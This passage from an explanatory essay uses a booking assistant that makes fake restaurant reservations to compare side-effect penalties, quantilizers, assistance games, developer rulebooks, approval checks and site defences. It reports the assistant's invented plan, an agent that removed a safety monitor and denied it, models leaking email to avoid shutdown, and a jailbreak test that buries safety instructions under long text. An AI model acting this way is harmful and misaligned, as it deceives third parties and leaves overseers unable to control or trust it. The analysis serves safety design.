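Any weight above about 0.83 gives the early sitting the highest score. The penalty also applies to the late cancellations, which the ban on false names did not cover, but only if the software counts changes along the way. The assistant has released the twelve tables by eight o'clock, so a penalty based only on the final booking record would include just one changed fact and leave the late-cancellation plan with 46 points.

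The result also depends on how much detail the software records about the restaurant. If it records only two facts, whether the user has a table and whether other people can easily get one, the fake reservations change both and an honest plan changes one. The weight would then have to exceed 10. Klassen and colleagues make this point about planning programs that learn their model of the world from data. Such a program can avoid only the effects it can describe, and a richer vocabulary lets it detect effects that its user never thought of.

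A more basic weakness of counting facts is that it treats all changes alike. Hiring the whole restaurant for a wedding party changes twenty tables, so it would lose more points than the fraud, even though the owner is delighted to agree.

### Counting lost options

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more selective measure in *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019). It counts only changes that make other states of the world harder to reach. For every possible state, the software estimates how easily the assistant could bring that state about after acting and how easily it could have done so after waiting. The penalty is the average loss:

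Change = average over all states of max(0, reachability after waiting − reachability after acting)

If a robot moves a vase, the penalty is small because the robot can move it back. The penalty is much larger if the robot breaks the vase, because it can then no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. "Stepwise" means that at each step, the software compares acting with waiting, rather than with a world in which the assistant never started.

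On Wednesday, the fake reservations are like the moved vase, because the assistant can cancel all twelve with a few clicks and hardly any state is out of reach. By a quarter past eight on Friday, it is too late to fill the dining room that evening. The software counts this loss only if its description of a state includes the date. Otherwise, a full dining room is still reachable, because the restaurant can fill up again on Saturday. The measure is good at detecting permanent damage, but it may miss the loss of one evening for the restaurant and its diners.

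Reachability here also covers only what the assistant can bring about, not what others can. Krakovna and colleagues explained in a later paper that side effects matter partly because people may want the agent to do other tasks in the same place afterwards. That reasoning protects the restaurant only if the user will want to eat there again.

Klassen and colleagues therefore look at what others can still do. In their example, the truck leaks oil on its way to a factory. The software considers where the beaver and the raccoon might want to go, and the truck does better by cleaning up a few patches of oil. They describe two versions of this idea, and the difference matters a lot for the restaurant.

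The first version counts the goals that a plan makes unreachable for others. Suppose nineteen other parties want to eat at the restaurant at eight, and the fake reservations leave seven tables. If the software checks each party separately, it finds that each could still book a table, so it counts no lost goals, even though twelve parties will go without.

The second version assumes that people follow particular habits and checks whether those habits still get them what they want. Suppose each of the nineteen parties always books its own favourite table, and none of them wants the user's table. The software now calculates that twelve parties will fail to get what they want. If it subtracts *v* points for each failure, the fake reservations score 48 − 12*v*, and the early sitting scores higher whenever *v* is above about 0.83.

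A penalty of this kind does apply to harmful means. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This definition is broader than the one used here, and it covers the blocked tables even though the plan depends on them. An awkward exception is a user who asks for "a room with nobody else in it", since that goal arguably prescribes the empty tables.

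But the penalty only subtracts points for harm, so a harmful plan with a large enough lead would still win. If the fake reservations led by thirty points, as in the noisier restaurant mentioned earlier, *v* would have to exceed 2.5 to prevent them. A designer could set it at 10 to be safe, but the assistant would then give up the last free table whenever another party wanted it and the next-best choice was less than ten points worse. The user would lose a table they were entitled to take, because the penalty is the same whether the other party loses out fairly or because of a lie.

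The software also needs information about what the strangers want. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible goals by hand in their experiments and suggest that software could learn them from data in real applications. They also say that the planning methods need to become more efficient, which would matter in a city with many more diners than their example has raccoons.

### Limiting the search

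Another approach keeps the formula but limits how hard the assistant pursues the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one such method in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer chooses a plan in four steps.

1. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted person would choose each plan.
2. It ranks the plans by score.
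3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, *q*.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

The last step divides the probability of each remaining plan by *q*, so no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If fake reservations have a probability of 0.001 there and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer makes them with a probability of at most 0.01. An ordinary maximiser that considered the plan would choose it every time.

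Suppose the trusted distribution assigns a probability of 70% to the usual table, 19.9% to the private room, 10% to the early sitting and 0.1% to the fake reservations. The designer can trade safety against the average score by changing *q*.

| *q* | Chance of fake reservations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 34.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 38.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 39.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 48.0 |

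Most of the honest improvement comes before *q* reaches 0.1. After that, nearly all of the increase in the score comes from fraud.

Best-of-*N* sampling has a similar bound. Choosing the best of *N* random plans makes any particular plan at most *N* times as likely as it was originally. This is why the earlier calculation gave about a 1% chance for ten plans, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. A developer who already uses best-of-*N* sampling can get much of this protection by keeping *N* small.

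The guarantee is useful only if harmful actions are rare in the distribution. If secretaries made fake reservations for one dinner in 1,000, which is too often to deserve much trust, an assistant with *q* at 0.1 could make them up to 10,000 times in a million requests. If trusted people did it once in ten million dinners, the limit would be one case in a million requests. Nobody has good records of how often people do this. A developer would probably use a language model to imitate them, and it would again be unclear what that model had learned.

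Quantilizers also give little protection against common bad habits. Many people book two restaurants and cancel one at the last minute. If this makes up 20% of the trusted distribution and scores well, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could do it every time.

The designer must also apply the method to whole plans. If the software chooses one action at a time, each choice can make a rare action ten times as likely, and after two such choices the factor can reach 100. A plan with thirteen bookings involves more than enough choices for this to happen.

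The limit also has a downside for the user, because the assistant sometimes ignores a better honest plan. For example, an assistant might discover that the restaurant has a quiet terrace that hardly anyone knows about. Using the terrace is a harmless and clever plan, but the limit applies to it just as it does to the fake reservations, because both plans are rare.

### Asking the user

The methods so far assume that the formula describes what the user wants. In an *assistance game*, the assistant treats what the user wants as unknown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the formal version in 2016. A person and a robot share a payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn from what the person says and does. The word "quiet" is then evidence that the user cares about noise, but not that the user cares about nothing else.

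Such an assistant has a reason to ask questions when the answer could change its choice. Suppose a user who doesn't mind the fake reservations would value them at 48, and one who objects would value them at −48. The early sitting is worth 38 to both. A question costs two points of the user's patience, and if the user objects, the assistant books the early sitting. When *p* is the chance that the user objects, the three options have these expected values:

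- Make the fake reservations without asking: 48 − 96*p*
- Ask first: 46 − 10*p*
- Book the early sitting without asking: 38

| Chance that the user objects | Fake reservations | Ask first | Early sitting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.0 | 45.9 | 38 | Fake reservations |
| 50% | 0 | 41.0 | 38 | Ask first |
| 90% | −38.4 | 37.0 | 38 | Early sitting |

Asking is worthwhile when the chance is between about 2.3% and 80%. Below that range the assistant goes ahead, and above it the assistant drops the idea without mentioning it. An assistant that understands people well should be above 80% for almost every user, so a good assistance game would usually prevent the fake reservations without troubling anyone.

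However, this calculation includes the restaurant and the other diners only through the user's feelings about them. If the assistant asks and the user says yes, it blocks the twelve tables, which happens half the time in the middle row of the table. Asking protects the user from an unwelcome plan, but it leaves the strangers dependent on someone who gains from their absence. A designer could add the strangers' payoffs to the game, but would then have to decide how much each person counts, which is again the problem of choosing weights.

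How the assistant asks also matters. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) suggests that a general question such as "Is quiet all you need?" is likely to fail. People leave things out because of what they believe about the task and the robot, so asking whether they have forgotten something doesn't help much. For example, someone who asks for tea would never think to specify that it must contain water.

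Their method asks the user how the job might be done. In their example, a user wants tea and a household robot is about to use the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user's plan is for the robot to fetch a ladder and take the good leaves from the top. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. But it can work out from the plan what the user expected to be true at the end, namely that the tea contains good leaves and that the robot has used the ladder. The unstated goal must be among those expectations. The robot then asks about them, using as few questions as it can, and finds another way to make good tea.

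A user who wants a quiet restaurant might explain, "I'd ring a few places and ask for a corner table." This user is imagining an evening when the restaurant knows how many guests are coming and strangers are eating at the other tables. The assistant can then ask the user whether those things matter, even if it never suspected that the user might object to fake guests.

The method doesn't help when the user answers that the strangers don't matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan set that problem aside and treat building a moral agent as separate from finding out what the user wants, but the restaurant example requires both.

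Answering questions takes effort too. Klassen and colleagues discuss one method that asks users which features of the world are safe to change, and another that offers them several plans to choose from. The second can catch even effects that the software can't represent, because the user may know about them. But the researchers point out that choosing a plan may take more effort than people have to spare.

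### Rules of conduct

Developers of language models mostly rely on written principles. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the code's one overriding objective as ensuring that people keep meaningful control over AI.

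Anthropic's constitution addresses the treatment of strangers most directly. Its standards for a good professional include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. That covers the restaurant's staff, whom the assistant deceives, and the other diners, whom it harms. It would also cover the late cancellations and the message about the flood, which the narrower bans didn't cover. The constitution generally puts ethics above helpfulness, so getting the user a quieter dinner wouldn't justify the harm or the deception.

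The Model Spec leads to a similar result for different reasons. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists minimising harm as one of the five values, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another is care, which means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. A lost evening's income is a foreseeable consequence of blocking twelve tables, and not turning up for the reservations breaks a social norm.

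Microsoft's draft does less to protect the restaurant. The bans that Woollacott lists cover things such as weapons, violent or sexual content, and offensive hacking. An assistant could obey all of them and still reserve the restaurant's tables for invented guests. Human control isn't enough to prevent this either, because the user in control might be happy with the result.

The documents also differ on actions that nobody requested. Anthropic's constitution sets a higher standard for these than for actions a user has asked for. This distinction fits the restaurant example well, because the user asked only for somewhere quiet and the assistant invented guests on its own initiative.

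OpenAI expects models to use initiative. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an assistant acting for a user should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world.

Mowshowitz reports that the new version moved that last rule from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The rule still applies for the person who only wanted a quiet dinner, because nobody overrode it. "Whatever it takes" shouldn't count as an explicit override, though an assistant might treat it as one. A user who openly said that the other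 diners didn't matter could perhaps switch the rule off. Those diners would then be protected only by other parts of the Spec, such as its root-level concern with breaking the law.

Mowshowitz quotes a new root-level rule that requires the model to treat side effects as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even when the task seems to be a simulation or an evaluation. Without such a rule, an assistant could wrongly conclude that the booking site was fake and that no restaurant would lose anything.

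All three developers want a model to accept failure rather than evade a rule. Microsoft's draft is the bluntest, requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in September 2026. Anthropic's constitution says it is much better to report that a task seems impossible than to subvert a safeguard. The Model Spec's rule against indirect action serves the same purpose. Any of these would have applied in the gym case, but they apply less clearly to the restaurant because an ordinary booking form may not state any limit for the assistant to evade.

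### Do written rules change behaviour?

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the new version appeared, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Woollacott writes that Microsoft isn't yet using its draft in training and plans a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

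*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about Anthropic's constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude write about 18,000 stories and conversations in which an AI system faces a difficult situation and follows the constitution's principles. They used these to train small add-ons for other companies' models of at most eight billion parameters. They then trained a second set on a handbook about doing careful work, with the ethical content left out, and subtracted its effect from that of the first.

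In one of their tests, a model with access to simulated email can harm people by leaking embarrassing information, either to achieve its goal or to avoid being shut down. The constitutional add-ons almost eliminated the leaks. Putting a summary of the constitution in the model's instructions helped more than a general safety message in this test, but had no significant effect on a broader set of misalignment tests. The results therefore favour training a model on the rules over simply showing them to it.

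The researchers also placed passages from old books between the safety instructions and an attempt to trick the model into answering a harmful request. The instructions became less effective as the passages got longer, until the model did worse than it would have with no instructions. A booking assistant that has just read the menus and reviews of forty restaurants may have a similar problem, although nobody is trying to trick it.

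The add-ons trained only on the handbook made models easier to trick. This is a small reason to doubt that a more conscientious assistant will also be more considerate, since making fake reservations well also requires care.

Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional add-ons made models refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in two tests, and made them worse at coding and using tools. The requests in those tests sound alarming, so an assistant wouldn't refuse that share of ordinary bookings. The loss in tool use may matter more, since an assistant books tables by using tools. A company could at least adjust the add-ons while the model is running, with a stronger setting for a suspicious session and a weaker one for everyday errands.

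These were small models, and Lowet and Kurzeja acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Later training can also undo much of the benefit, as it did in experiments by Khursheed and colleagues.

### Approval and narrow access

A user who can't be sure of an assistant's principles can still limit what it does. After the gym case, ASD advised individuals to give AI agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve third-party services or other users.

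A restaurant reservation is about as low-risk as tasks get, at least for the user, but it involves a third-party service and affects other customers. Under the first recommendation, most people would let the assistant book on its own, but under the second they would check every booking.

Whether a check works depends on what the user sees. Nearly everyone would approve a message that says "Arrange a quiet dinner at eight for no extra cost?" Thirteen separate requests, twelve of them under unfamiliar names, would alarm most people by the second or third. The best check is probably a single summary that gives the number of reservations and the name on each.

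Even a good summary takes time to read. Suppose, as before, that one request in 10,000 would lead to fake reservations, and that each summary takes fifteen seconds to read. Users would spend nearly 42 hours reading for each case they caught. Each catch would prevent a loss of £960, or about £23 per hour of reading, provided that nobody approves a bad plan by mistake. But people who have approved several hundred sensible bookings are unlikely to read the next one as carefully. Most of the benefit would also go to the restaurants rather than to the users doing the reading.

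The assistant could interrupt less often if it asked only about unusual actions. OpenAI (2025), in an earlier version of the Model Spec, told models to work out which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. For bookings, a simple program could require approval for a second reservation on the same evening, a name other than the user's, or any change to someone else's booking. If the program flagged one request in 100, including every case of fake reservations, users would spend about 25 minutes reading approval requests for each such case. They would also be more likely to notice something odd, because approval requests would be rare.

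Approval has the same weakness as asking the user in an assistance game. It prevents only plans that the user dislikes, so a user who wants the empty room can still approve all twelve tables.

The company that supplies the assistant could narrow its access by building the booking tool to hold only one reservation per user per evening. This wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions, because the assistant couldn't book more tables through the tool even if it invented guests. The limit has to be in the tool's code, because an assistant may reason its way around a written instruction. It also has to cover every route to the restaurant, since an assistant with a web browser can fill in the restaurant's form directly, and one that can make phone calls can make twelve bookings by phone.

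This restriction would inconvenience users with unusual but honest plans. A person choosing between two restaurants would have to decide sooner, and the couple with the wedding party would need special permission. That seems acceptable for a product used by millions of people, since couples rarely hold a wedding party without any planning. Limiting the browser would be a greater loss, because much of the assistant's usefulness comes from using websites its makers have never heard of.

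### What booking sites can do

The restaurant, or at least the company that runs its booking page, can also protect itself. ASD says that organisations developing websites and online services should scan their software for vulnerabilities and properly authenticate users, with effort suited to the organisation's size and risks. For the gym, this would have meant checking who was cancelling a reservation, but the restaurant's form has no such flaw for a scan to find.

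The restaurant's site would need its own limits. It could allow one reservation for each verified phone number, hold a sudden run of bookings until a staff member has checked them, or ask guests to confirm on Friday morning and release the tables of those who don't. These checks work against any assistant, however its developer trained it, and against human pranksters.

They also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A guest who misses the Friday message loses a table, and someone without a mobile phone can't book at all. A small restaurant that confirms by telephone would need an hour to call twenty parties for three minutes each. An assistant with several phone numbers and a synthetic voice might still confirm every booking it made for invented guests.

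A deposit is harder to get round because someone has to provide the money. In the worked example, £10 a table was enough to make the early sitting the better plan. The restaurant can return the deposit when guests arrive, so most honest customers get their money back. Those who fall ill on the day lose £10, and some people will choose a restaurant that doesn't ask for a deposit. A restaurant already struggling to fill its tables may prefer to accept the risk of not asking for one.
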